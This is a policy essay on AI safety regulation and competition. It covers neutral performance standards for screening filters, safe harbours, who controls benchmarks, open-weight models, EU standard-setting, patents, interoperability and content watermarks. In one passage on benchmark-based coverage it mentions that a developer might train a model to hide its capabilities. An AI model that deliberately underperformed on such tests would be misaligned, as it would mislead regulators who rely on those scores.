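A regulator can accept an alternative safeguard only if the law sets out what every safeguard must achieve. For car exhaust this was simple, because an instrument could measure grams of pollutant per mile. Nobody can measure a catastrophe that has not happened, so an AI law has to rely on test scores, the developer's own plans, or a method that officials believe will work.

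### Matching the type of rule to the harm

According to *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), which type of rule will work depends largely on how costly it is for the government to measure the harm and how much firms differ from one another and change from year to year.

| | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ or their technology changes |
|---|---|---|
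| Harm is cheap to measure | Performance or design standard | Performance standard |
| Harm is costly to measure | Design standard | Management-based rule |

A design standard suits similar firms because one solution fits them all, and an inspector only has to check that the solution is in place. A performance standard lets each firm find its own cheapest method, but the regulator has to be able to measure the result. If the regulator can neither measure the result nor name a method that suits everyone, it can still require firms to study their own risks and act on what they find.

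American meat plants, for example, differ widely, and inspectors cannot see or smell most bacteria on carcasses. Since 1996 the Department of Agriculture has required each plant to identify the points where contamination could occur, set a limit at each, monitor it and correct any failure. The plant chooses the limits and the equipment.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI needs the same treatment. Models differ in design and use, they change quickly, and their harmful outputs are often too numerous or too hard to define for an outsider to monitor. They make an exception for narrow tasks. Regulators can use the same test for an AI braking system as for any other braking system, and a law could require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks how to harm themselves.

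Studies have found less toxic air pollution in states with prevention-planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food plants had to plan for safety. Those harms are common enough to count, but AI catastrophes would be so rare that accident figures could not show whether developers' plans were working. The studies therefore support planning rules for AI only indirectly.

For competition, a management-based rule has a clear advantage, because it creates no compulsory market for any one safeguard. But it also leaves the developer to decide how much safety to aim for. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm first decides whether to plan and then whether to carry out the plan. Let M be the firm's gain from carrying it out, which is negative if the safeguard costs more than it saves the firm, and let P be the penalty the firm expects if it plans but does not act. It will act only if

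M > −P

Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $6 million more than it saved. If the fine is $1 million and the regulator catches half of all violations, the expected penalty, P, is $0.5 million, and the developer will not implement the safeguard. P would have to exceed $6 million for the developer to implement it.

Forcing firms to carry out their plans can also discourage them from planning. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a firm sees a 10 percent chance that a study will uncover an improvement worth $1 million to it, so the study is worth $100,000 before its own cost. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the study will uncover an improvement that benefits only the public, and the regulator would make the firm carry it out at a cost of $2 million, the firm expects to lose $100,000 and prefers not to do the study. An AI developer has the same reason to avoid a test that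 might reveal a dangerous capability, so the law has to require the test as well as the response.

Even then, a developer can write a weak plan and follow it perfectly. Congress's auditors found in 2002 that inspectors in meat plants typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plants' safety plans. But the Department of Agriculture had never relied on plans alone, because its 1996 rules also set performance standards for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. A court struck down the *Salmonella* standard in 2001 because it partly measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant.

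AI law could combine the two types in the same way, using a management-based rule for catastrophic risk as a whole and requiring a measured result for a few well-defined dangers. The court's objection is relevant here too. A company that adapts someone else's model could fail a test because of how the original developer trained the model, so the test should measure something the covered company controls.

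### Laws that already favour neutral wording

Article 2.8 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade already requires governments, wherever appropriate, to specify product rules "in terms of performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics". Article 2.7 also requires them to give "positive consideration" to accepting another country's different rules as equivalent if those rules achieve the same objectives. However, the agreement covers goods, not services, and a model that customers use over the internet may count as a service. Only governments can bring a case under the agreement, so a company that loses its market because a rule names a particular safeguard would have to persuade its own government to complain.

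American law on household products is stricter. Under the U.S. Code's *Consumer product safety standards*, the Consumer Product Safety Commission may issue only performance requirements and requirements for warnings or instructions. Until Congress changed the law in 1981, the Commission could also regulate a product's composition, design or construction, and it had to use performance requirements only where feasible. The table-saw proposal complied with the current law, but that law did nothing about SawStop's patents.

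Congress can also waive the limits it has placed on an agency. In 1990 it ordered makers of automatic garage doors to follow a named private standard and provided that the Consumer Product Safety Commission's usual limits would not apply. An AI statute could likewise require a named safeguard and waive such limits.

*Circular No. A-119*, from the White House budget office (OMB), lists factors that federal agencies should weigh when they consider using a technical standard. These include whether the standard sets "performance rather than design criteria, where feasible" and whether small and medium-sized firms can comply with it. The circular also recommends that agencies consider accepting other suitable standards as alternative means of compliance. The circular would apply to the Commerce Department if it wrote the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements, but officials weighing a list of factors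 could still decide that something else matters more.

EU public procurement law offers the most practical model. Under Article 42 of Directive 2014/24/EU, a public buyer may not normally name a make, patent or process in a way that favours particular firms. If it cannot describe what it needs in any other way, it may use a name but must add the words "or equivalent". A bidder can then prove by any appropriate means that its product does the same job.

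An Irish case shows why a requirement should include the words "or equivalent". In the 1980s the town of Dundalk invited bids for a water main and required pipes certified under an Irish standard. Only one manufacturer in the world, an Irish company, held that certificate. The council refused to consider a bid that used Spanish pipes made to an international standard. In 1988 the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland, observing that if the council had added "or equivalent", it could have checked the quality of the Spanish pipes without excluding them from the start.

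The court extended the idea from certificates to materials in January 2025. A Flemish network operator had specified sewer pipes of clay and concrete, which shut out DYKA, a maker of plastic pipes. The court held that a buyer who names a material must add "or equivalent" unless the purpose of the contract leaves no alternative. An AI rule that names a technique has the same fault as the Flemish specification, even if it names no product. Procurement law binds public buyers, not legislatures, but a legislature can still borrow the "or equivalent" clause.

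### How AI laws leave the method open

California's SB 53 is almost completely neutral, because a large developer's framework need only describe how it "approaches" tasks such as setting risk thresholds and applying safeguards. But the law sets no minimum level of safety, so two developers with very different safeguards can both comply.

The FRONTIER Act would go further for the largest developers, whose verifiers would test for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the U.S. House text, this depends on whether a model's benefits outweigh its risk, so the test could favour established products.

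Suppose two very large developers use identical safeguards, and each has a model with a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss from each model is $1 billion a year. The leader's model passes because it is popular and brings benefits of $20 billion a year, while its rival's model fails because it is new and brings only $0.8 billion. The leader could drop a safeguard, double its risk and still pass.

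Real verifiers may not do the sum so literally, and a popular model may carry more risk because more people use it. But a person who wants help with a weapon needs only one account, so risk will not always grow in proportion to benefits. A drafter could avoid the problem by setting the same risk ceiling for every model and requiring any safeguard that reduces expected harm by more than it costs.

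Coglianese and Lazer warn against vague wording for a different reason. If a rule requires "appropriate" procedures, neither the firm nor the inspector may know what that means, and some inspectors will read the ambiguity in the firm's favour. Adding detail makes enforcement easier but takes away the flexibility that justified the rule. In their case studies, Massachusetts asked firms to make a reasonable effort to identify ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, while federal rules on chemical accidents required a plant's instructions to cover a list of eight stages of operation, from start-up to equipment inspection. The federal list is a useful model for AI because it specifies the subjects a plan must cover and lets the firm decide how to address them.

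The EU's Code of Practice relies heavily on the term "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. If one company's patented filter is at the forefront, a strict reading would make that filter the standard for everyone. Two other passages make this less likely. An introductory recital recognises developers who achieve "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means". The Code's security commitment is firmer because it requires a developer that departs from certain listed measures to use alternatives that meet the same objectives. Drafters should copy the security commitment, because it specifies what a developer has to prove.

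### Four drafts of the screening rule

The invented screening rule can be written in at least four ways. In the earlier comparison, only A's filter blocked at least 99 percent of prohibited requests while refusing at most 1 percent of ordinary ones. Suppose that A and D use a second model to read each finished answer, B reads signals inside the main model while that model writes its answer, and C examines the user's request before the main model sees it. A fifth company, E, sells no filter but has trained its own model to block 99.1 percent of prohibited requests and refuse 0.9 percent of ordinary ones.

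| Draft | What a developer must do | Who passes |
|---|---|---|
| Named product | Install A's filter | A |
| Named technique | Have a second model read each finished answer | A, D |
| Measured result | Block at least 99% and refuse at most 1% on the official test | A, E |
| Measured result with alternatives | Reach the same result by any proven combination of measures, on any accepted test | A, E, B and C with additions |

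The first draft gives A a monopoly by name. The second allows D, which blocks the fewest prohibited requests, and excludes B, C and E, which all block more. If one company held a patent on reading finished answers, the second draft would also give that company a monopoly.

The third draft is a proper performance standard, but developers that cannot train a model as well as E still have only one supplier to buy from unless E decides to sell. A drafter therefore has to count the suppliers that other developers can use separately from the developers that can supply themselves.

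The fourth draft could read like this:

> (1) A covered developer must ensure that its system blocks at least 99 percent of prohibited requests and refuses at most 1 percent of ordinary requests. (2) The developer may prove this with any test on the regulator's list, which must contain at least two tests from independent owners that neither develop AI models nor sell safeguards. (3) The developer may instead use any other measure or combination of measures that it shows to give at least equal protection. The regulator must decide within 60 days and publish its reasons. (4) Every 12 months the regulator must review the percentages and the tests, and publish the number of independent suppliers that meet them.

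Under the third clause, B could combine its filter, which lets through 1.3 percent of prohibited requests, with a system that suspends accounts after repeated blocked requests. If a trial showed that suspensions halved this figure, the combination would block 99.35 percent. C refuses too many ordinary requests, 1.8 percent. It could send refused requests to a slower, more accurate check that releases half of the harmless ones, which would bring refusals down to 0.9 percent. If the check also released a few prohibited requests, C might still block 99.1 percent.

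D could try B's method, but it would reach only 98.95 percent. A test with 10,000 prompts can't reliably distinguish that from the mark, so D should get another attempt with fresh prompts. The regulator has to limit the number of attempts, or a product slightly below the mark will eventually pass by luck.

Developers could now buy from three companies instead of one, and the required percentages are unchanged. However, some of the evidence is weaker, because it is much harder to know whether a suspended attacker will open another account than to count how many prompts a filter blocks. If the prohibited requests concern biological weapons, the regulator should require a trial in which skilled testers try to open new accounts after being suspended.

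The yearly review addresses a different weakness, which is that attackers learn and last year's prompts become too easy. The regulator will then want to raise the mark. If it raises the mark only to a level that two independent suppliers have reached, it keeps a choice of suppliers but delays the benefit of a better product. For a minor harm, the delay is probably worth accepting. For a catastrophic one, the regulator could settle the price and licence terms with the leading supplier and then raise the mark without waiting for a second.

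### When a safe harbour becomes compulsory

A regulator may want to help small developers by making one filter a safe harbour. Developers could still legally use something else, but they may not risk it.

Suppose the approved filter costs $3 million a year. A developer has its own, equally effective safeguard that costs $2 million, plus $0.5 million to prove that it works. If there is a 10 percent chance that the regulator will reject the proof and delay a release, at a cost of $10 million, the safeguard's expected total cost is $3.5 million. The developer therefore buys the approved filter, and the filter's owner could raise its price by almost $0.5 million without losing the sale.

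The FRONTIER Act creates this kind of pressure. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it assessed turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. A cautious verifier will therefore tend to recommend the safeguard that other verifiers recommend, even though no regulation requires it. Weakening the penalty would be a poor solution because the penalty gives verifiers a reason to be careful.

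Making alternatives less risky would be better. In the example, a binding decision before the developer builds the safeguard into its product would remove the risk of delay and cut the expected cost to $2.5 million. Any safe harbour should also include at least two products that use different technology. Once the regulator accepts a new method, its decision should cover every developer that uses the method in the same way. The company that paid for the evidence may resent helping its rivals, so the regulator could pay for the first test of each new method.

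### Who controls the test

A neutral pass mark means little if one company controls the test. Suppose A wrote the 10,000 prompts. It could choose prompts that its own filter handles well, train the filter on them, charge competitors for access to them or change them just before a competitor's examination. The test could favor A's filter even if A acted honestly, because engineers naturally test for the attacks they have already thought of.

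OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a well-known mathematics benchmark, and had access to the problems and most of the solutions. Many people learned of this only after OpenAI had announced a record score. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and Epoch withheld some solutions as a check. But if a law had made a FrontierMath score a condition for selling a model, OpenAI's competitors would have had good reason to object.

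Suppliers can train on the test prompts if the regulator publishes them, but if the prompts stay secret, a supplier that fails cannot tell whether the test was unfair. The regulator can address both problems by using new prompts in each round and publishing the old ones afterwards, so that suppliers can challenge them before the next round.

Accepting several tests reduces the power of each test's owner but lets developers choose the easiest. To make the tests about equally hard to pass, the regulator can run them all on the same group of filters and adjust the pass marks. If one test has a pass mark of 99 percent, and filters that block 99 percent on it typically block 96 percent on a harder test, the harder test's pass mark should be about 96 percent. The adjustment will be rough, because one test may be harder for filters that check requests and the other harder for filters that check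 answers.

The federal bill takes a promising approach by requiring each applicant for a verifier's licence to propose its own benchmarks, technologies and methods. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must find every element adequate. Several tests could therefore be in use at once, though the bill does not require anyone to check that they are equally strict. The regulator can revoke a licence if advances in technology make the verifier's methods obsolete.

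King also proposes using benchmarks to decide which models the law covers. A model that scored high enough on any of a set of benchmarks chosen and updated by the Commerce Department would be covered even if its training had used little computing power. This would catch efficient models that a compute threshold misses, but a developer would then gain from low scores for itself and high scores for its competitors, so it might train a model to hide what it can do. The department should own such benchmarks itself or buy them from groups that do not depend on developers for money.

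### Models that users can download

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download the models and run them on their own computers. Other companies can then build products without paying a developer for every answer, which makes open models an important source of competition. A safety rule can accidentally exclude these models if its drafter assumes that the developer always runs the model.

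California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, originally required developers to be able to shut a model down, but no developer can shut down copies on other people's machines. After supporters of open models protested, the bill's sponsor limited the duty to copies under the developer's control.

The screening rule has a similar difficulty. A developer can include a filter with a downloadable model, but users can delete it. B's suspensions don't help either, because users of a downloadable model have no accounts to suspend. If the regulator tests the model with its filter in place, the developer passes even though the filter won't stop determined users. Requiring safeguards that survive every attempt to remove them would probably fail every downloadable model, which would amount to a ban that the rule's drafters never debated.

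A more useful test would give skilled testers a fixed amount of time and computing power to remove the safeguards, then measure how much help the model gives. Some methods may do well on such a test. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models were small and could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. The experiment supports leaving room in the rule for downloadable models, but it does not yet show that large ones can meet it.

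The wording of the FRONTIER Act mostly avoids the problem. Its cybersecurity requirement applies to "nonpublic" weights, so a developer does not break it by publishing a model. Releasing weights can count as a substantial modification, in which case the developer must publish a new transparency report no later than the release. That is the right time to assess the risk, since nobody can recall a model afterwards. One definition could still cause trouble, because developers must report "loss of control" of a model as an incident, and the bill does not explain whether deliberately giving a model away counts.

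Under another provision, information does not count towards catastrophic risk if people can already find it in a substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A newcomer therefore cannot defend its downloadable model by arguing that it gives no more help with a weapon than an older model does. This prevents one careless release from excusing later ones. But the first company to publish a dangerous model may keep its users while later companies have to withhold their own models, even if a second release would add little to the danger.

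### Controlling releases without published criteria

All of these checks require a text that someone can read. For much of 2026, the U.S. government controlled some releases without one. In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) described the result as licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

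Officials may have had good reasons in each case, since a new danger may not fit any existing rule and a published list of concerns could help attackers. But without criteria, a developer can't know which safeguards would satisfy the government, a supplier can't design a product to provide them, and nobody can count how many companies would pass. A developer that talks to officials every week is likely to guess better than one that doesn't. Even if officials treat every company fairly, other developers can't check that they do.

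The FRONTIER Act would replace much of this discretion with a procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could provisionally suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination. A final order would need written findings stating the facts and reasons, and the Secretary would normally have to publish the order. If the Commerce Department had published methods for assessing the risk, it would have to apply them before making the findings. However, the bill does not require the department to publish any methods. Adding a deadline for publishing them would give developers something to test against.

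The bill would also make this procedure the government's only way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still restrict a model under other laws on other grounds, such as ordinary export policy.

An emergency order can demand a specified safeguard, but the bill also has a provision that resembles an equivalence clause. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it. Even if the developer has not met those criteria, the Secretary must lift the order if the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk without the order. A developer could therefore install a different safeguard, show that it removes the danger and apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. A drafter could better protect competition by adding a requirement that any order naming a safeguard also state the result the safeguard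 must achieve.

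## Technical standards, patents and interoperability

A rule that requires a result, such as "blocks 99 percent of prohibited requests", means little until someone lists the requests and describes the test. Legislatures often leave that work to a technical standard, a document in which a committee of specialists sets out requirements, test methods or data formats. Fewer people read the standard than the law, but its wording can favour one supplier just as easily.

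### How a law borrows a standard

A law can cite one dated edition of a standard or whatever edition is current. American federal agencies must cite a dated edition, because a reference in a regulation covers only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register approved. A dated reference stops a standards committee from changing the law by revising the standard, but the law may go on requiring an outdated test. A reference to the current edition avoids that problem but lets the committee change the law, perhaps in one supplier's favour.

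In 2008 the US Congress made a private toy safety standard, ASTM F963, mandatory. When the standard's publisher notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission of a revision, the revision becomes mandatory after 180 days unless the agency decides within 90 days that it does not improve safety. An AI law could copy this procedure and also let the regulator delay a revision that would leave fewer than two independent suppliers.

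The drafter must also decide whether the standard is compulsory or a safe harbour, and whether to recognise more than one. A safe harbour, unlike a compulsory standard, lets developers comply in other ways, although they may avoid doing so for fear that the regulator will reject their evidence. Recognising a second standard weakens each committee's power, but the regulator then has to check that both require about the same protection.

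### The EU's standards for high-risk AI

The EU combines a dated reference with a safe harbour. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard, known as a harmonised standard, gets a "presumption of conformity", which means public authorities have to prove that its product breaks the law, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A company may use another method, but it then has to prove compliance itself.

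The standards being prepared for the AI Act cover high-risk systems, such as hiring software, but not general-purpose models. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to cover ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. In February 2026 the Commission said it was concerned that the work was running late.

The first of these standards, EN 18286, took legal effect on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. In July the responsible committee, JTC 21, still had 35 documents in development, and Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) lists risk management, logging and cybersecurity among the drafts. The delay matters less than it did, because the EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and it will not take full effect until 2028,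 according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

EN 18286 sets requirements for a company's quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. Such a standard creates work for consultants, but it does not give filter suppliers a captive market. The European Commission rejected the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet the same legal duty because it rests on a different concept of risk. Companies that had already paid for ISO/IEC 42001 certification therefore have more work to do, and some may spend more than they expected.

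Small firms have the most difficulty implementing technical standards. *Making digital regulation work*, based on interviews with 23 European AI providers, found that a company realistically needs 6 to 12 months to implement a single standard. A start-up with one compliance officer cannot work on several standards at once, as a large company with separate teams can.

Outsiders cannot easily find out who writes JTC 21's standards. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they took part in the committee. Corporations employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55 percent. Universities and think tanks accounted for 16 percent and civil society for 9 percent. The Commission answered with a survey of the committee's experts, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and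 independents made up more than half. Neither count is reliable. The first missed people who do not advertise their committee work. The second depends on who replied, and its "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients.

The number of seats matters because the committee works by consensus and a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that seven people from different countries all supported the same view and turned out to have the same line manager. Small firms do have some influence, as their representative, Small Business Standards, leads the working group that wrote the quality management standard and is writing the one on risk management.

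Committee rules forbid participants from revealing other participants' identities or employers without consent, and the Commission says it has no record of the experts' employers. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (November 2026) found no maladministration but suggested ways to make the process more transparent. For competition, the most useful disclosure would be each expert's employer and paying clients. The committee could then treat colleagues from one company as a single voice when judging consensus.

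The Commission's own review offers some protection. Its checklist covers whether tests are reproducible and whether requirements concern the product rather than the company's resources, so a standard that demanded a laboratory with fifty staff should fail. But none of the criteria that the Commission described to the Ombudsman addresses how many suppliers could meet the standard.

*Article 41*, on the European Commission's AI Act website, lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if no suitable standard is available and the standards bodies have refused a request, missed the deadline, or produced standards that don't meet the request or do too little to protect fundamental rights. Following the specifications gives the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard, and a company that departs from them must show that its solution is at least equivalent. The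 power also covers general-purpose models, so a common specification could one day describe safeguards for frontier developers. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to use this power.

Common specifications would move the drafting from a committee on which large companies have many seats to the Commission, which has less engineering experience. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, from the Swedish trade agency, also warns of unsettled copyright questions and fragmentation. In October 2026 the Commission proposed clearer rules for using common specifications and wider use of outside specifications, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission said the changes would widen participation for smaller firms. SMEUnited, which represents such firms, fears that the proposal would reduce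 their role to supporting EU legislation, according to EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026).

### How a patent can control a neutral text

A fair committee can still write a standard that one company controls through a patent. A patent ends with numbered claims, each listing the elements of an invention, and anyone who uses all the elements of one claim infringes the patent. A patent is standard-essential if every way of following the standard uses all the elements of at least one claim.

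Suppose a standard requires a second model to score each finished answer, and one company has patented that step. Before the committee adopts the standard, a developer could use a different method that costs $0.5 million a year more, so it would pay at most $0.5 million a year for a licence. Once the standard is compulsory, the developer's only alternative to a licence is to leave the market. The patent owner can then demand a large part of the developer's profit, although the invention is no better than before.

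Dividing the patents among several owners can make matters worse. Suppose that screening a million answers is worth at most $120 more to any customer than it costs to provide, that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and that competing filter suppliers pass royalties on in full. The table shows what happens if every supplier needs a licence from every owner.

| Patent owners | Royalty each | Total royalty | Screening sold, compared with no royalties |
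|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | $60 | One half |
| 2 | $40 | $80 | One third |
| 5 | $20 | $100 | One sixth |

Each patent owner ignores the sales that the others lose because of its royalty. Five separate owners together earn little more than half of what a single owner would, so they have reason to form a patent pool, which sells one licence to all the patents. A drafter who counts patent owners as if they were competing suppliers would therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

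In the best-known American case of a regulation involving an undisclosed patent, California's Air Resources Board set limits in 1991 on eight properties of petrol, such as its sulphur content and the temperature at which half of it evaporates. The oil company Unocal had given the board research on how these properties affected exhaust and told it that the data were "nonproprietary". Unocal had applied for a patent on low-emission petrol in December 1990.

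Unocal received the patent in 1994 and announced it in early 1995, after other refiners had spent billions of dollars preparing for the new limits. Unocal then sued them for infringement, and a jury set damages at 5.75 cents a gallon. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which brought a case against Unocal in 2003, estimated that the patents could cost California drivers more than $500 million a year.

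Unocal argued that the constitutional right to petition the government protected what it had told the board. An FTC administrative judge largely agreed and dismissed the complaint. In 2004 the full Commission reinstated it, holding that the protection did not extend to deliberate falsehoods told to an agency that relied on the company for facts. The Commission never decided whether Unocal had deceived the board, because Chevron bought Unocal in 2005 and agreed in a settlement to stop enforcing the patents.

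The refiners got relief about nine years after the petrol rules took effect. The board could have learned of the risk in 1991 by asking everyone who supplied data to list their patents and pending applications. The request would have had to include applications because Unocal had no patent yet.

### Four ways to deal with patents

| Remedy | When it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Before adoption | Reveals the patent but does not limit its price |
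| FRAND commitment | Before adoption | Courts may need years to decide what is reasonable |
| Patent pledge | Before or after adoption | Binds only the owner that makes it, often with conditions |
| Compulsory licence | After an owner refuses | Slow, and available only on strict conditions |

A duty to disclose patents takes little effort to meet and should come first, because the committee can still choose a different method. It will not reveal patents whose owners did not take part in the process. International standards bodies such as ISO ask patent owners to declare whether they will license free of charge, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, or not at all. If an owner refuses to license a patent, the standard must not depend on it.

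FRAND terms are vague about price. In 2010 Motorola asked Microsoft for 2.25 percent of the price of each product that used its patents on a Wi-Fi standard, and the same again for its patents on a video standard. For a $200 games console, that meant $4.50 per standard. In 2013 a federal judge set the rates at about 3.5 cents for the Wi-Fi patents and 0.6 cents for the video patents, both less than a hundredth of what Motorola had asked. Microsoft could afford to litigate, but a small developer might have had to pay Motorola's price or withdraw its product.

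The European Commission proposed in 2023 to reduce such disputes with a patent register and a procedure for estimating fair royalties before a lawsuit. It withdrew the proposal in October 2025, and the European Parliament has asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the withdrawal, according to the European Parliament's *Standard essential patents (SEP) regulation*. *The Proposed EU Regulation for Standard Essential Patents*, by Erixon, Guinea and Pandya, argues that the plan would have undermined innovation and created legal confusion. Its concern for inventors' incentives is reasonable, and a regulator can address much of it by agreeing a price with the inventor before adoption.

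A pledge to license patents for free avoids disputes over price, but it may cover too few patents, as happened when SawStop offered only one.

Compulsory licensing is for owners that refuse to cooperate. Section 308 of the US Clean Air Act, which Congress passed in 1970, sets out the following conditions and steps:

1. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency applies to the Attorney General.
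2. The Attorney General finds that someone needs the patent to comply with the Act's rules on new industrial plants, hazardous pollutants or motor vehicles.
3. The patent is in public or commercial use, or intended for it, and is not otherwise reasonably available.
4. There is no reasonable alternative method of complying.
5. The lack of a licence may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly.
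6. The Attorney General certifies these findings to a federal district court.
7. After a hearing, the court may order the owner to license the patent on reasonable terms that the court sets.

No court is known to have ordered a licence under section 308. That may mean that the threat was enough to make owners negotiate, or that the procedure is too cumbersome to use. A company that needs the patent cannot start the court case itself, and the section does not protect it from an infringement suit while two government officials and a judge consider the matter. An AI law could use the same conditions with a faster procedure:

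> (1) Anyone who proposes or comments on a safety specification must disclose every patent and pending application that they or their affiliates hold and that a developer would probably infringe by complying. (2) The regulator may not make the specification compulsory until each owner of a disclosed patent or application has committed, in a form that binds later owners, to license all developers free of charge or at a stated maximum price. (3) An owner that knowingly fails to disclose a patent may not enforce it against anyone for complying. (4) If another patent proves necessary and no reasonable alternative exists, a developer may apply to a court for a licence. Until the court decides, the developer may use the invention if it pays a provisional royalty into a court account.

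The second paragraph gives an owner some power to delay the rule by refusing to sign. The regulator should therefore be free to adopt a specification that includes at least one other workable method and keeps the owner's method as an option.

### Patents on alignment methods

No patent on an alignment method or safety layer is publicly known to have prevented a developer from complying with an AI safety law. AI companies do hold patents on related technology. Google, for example, has patented the transformer, the design behind most language models, but is not known to have sued a competitor over it.

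Developers published several of the main alignment methods early. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers described learning from human preferences in a 2017 paper. In 2022, Anthropic published constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles. Nobody can now validly patent what those papers disclosed unless they applied in time. Improvements can still be patented, and a standard could require one of them.

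OpenAI pledged in 2024 to use its patents only defensively. The pledge does not protect anyone who threatens OpenAI with a claim or harms the company or its users. A competitor could reasonably ask whether winning OpenAI's customers counts as harm. A pledge covering patents on a legally required safeguard should state its exceptions more precisely. Even then, an AI developer's pledge would not bind a company that owns patents but sells no AI, and such a company has little reason to fear a countersuit.

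American courts have made broad software patents harder to defend. In April 2025 a federal appeals court held that merely applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable. But later that year the US patent office revived a DeepMind application for a method of training a model on new tasks without losing what it had already learned, and told its examiners to follow that decision. A specific training method therefore has a reasonable chance of approval.

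A patent search today would also miss many applications filed since June 2025, because patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing. Safety laws may make existing patents easier to enforce. An outsider usually cannot see how a developer trained its model, but a published safety framework may describe the method in enough detail for a patent owner to sue.

### Interfaces that let developers change suppliers

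Even without patents, a developer may depend on its supplier because switching is expensive. An interoperability clause lowers that cost by requiring products to work through a shared, public interface. For example, the Clean Air Act has for decades required the connectors for a car's emission diagnostics to be "standard and uniform on all motor vehicles", and forbidden carmakers to require an access code or a device that only they sell. An independent garage can therefore read the faults in any make of car.

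The interface for an output filter could specify what the developer's system sends (such as the request and the draft answer) and what the filter returns (such as a risk score, the type of danger and a decision to release or block). The specification must be free to use. If the owner can change it, competitors need notice and time to adapt.

A text-only interface would exclude some good safeguards, such as Filter B in the earlier example, which reads signals inside the main model. These signals differ from one model to another. A clause could instead require a company that supplies both a model and a filter to give competing filters the same access to the model as its own filter has. The competing filters could run on the model owner's machines to protect the model's weights.

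A shared format for test results is just as useful. Each record would contain the prompt, the main model's answer, the filter's version and threshold, and the filter's decision. Suppose a developer that changes filters must repeat a $2 million test programme because the old results are in a format that only its current vendor can read. That vendor can charge almost $2 million more than a competitor before the developer leaves. With a shared format, the developer could reuse the prompts and the main model's recorded answers, and would pay only to run the new filter on them.

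The law, as well as contracts, should give developers the right to replace a safety layer. It could read: "A supplier may not prevent a developer from replacing its safety layer with another that gives at least equal protection in the same system." The phrase "in the same system" matters because a filter that works well with one model may work badly with another. The developer could run the new filter alongside the old one for a few weeks, with both allowed to block answers, and switch only after the results are good enough.

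An exception should apply when a model supplier is itself responsible for preventing catastrophic misuse. Such a supplier can reasonably refuse to let a customer remove its filter for biological weapons, since the customer might want a weaker one. The customer could still add a second filter of its choice. From January 12, 2027, the EU's Data Act forbids cloud providers from charging customers for moving to another provider, which may help developers whose filters run as a cloud service.

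### Rules on marking AI-generated content

The closest thing to a compulsory safety layer in current AI law is a mark identifying AI-generated content. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to add a machine-readable mark to the output. The technical solution must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible. The duty began to apply in August 2026, with a few extra months for systems already on the market.

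The first of the two main methods attaches a signed record to the file. C2PA, an open standard from a coalition founded in 2021 by companies including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, works this way. The software writes a statement of how it made the image, computes a short digital fingerprint of the file, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature and see whether the file has changed, but a screenshot of the image does not include the record.

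The second method, a watermark, hides a signal in the content itself. Google's SynthID does this for images, audio, video and text. In a simplified version of its text method, the model draws two candidate words at each step. A secret key and the preceding words assign every possible word a score of 0 or 1, as if by coin toss. The model then uses the candidate with the higher score. Ordinary text averages 0.5. If the candidates always differ, watermarked text averages 0.75, because both candidates score 0 only a quarter of the time.

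Over 200 words, chance typically moves the average by about 0.035, so an average of 0.75 is unmistakable. If half the pairs contain the same word twice because only one word makes sense, the average falls to 0.625, which is still above 0.5 by three and a half times that amount. A detector with a different key gets an average of about 0.5, so it doesn't detect the watermark.

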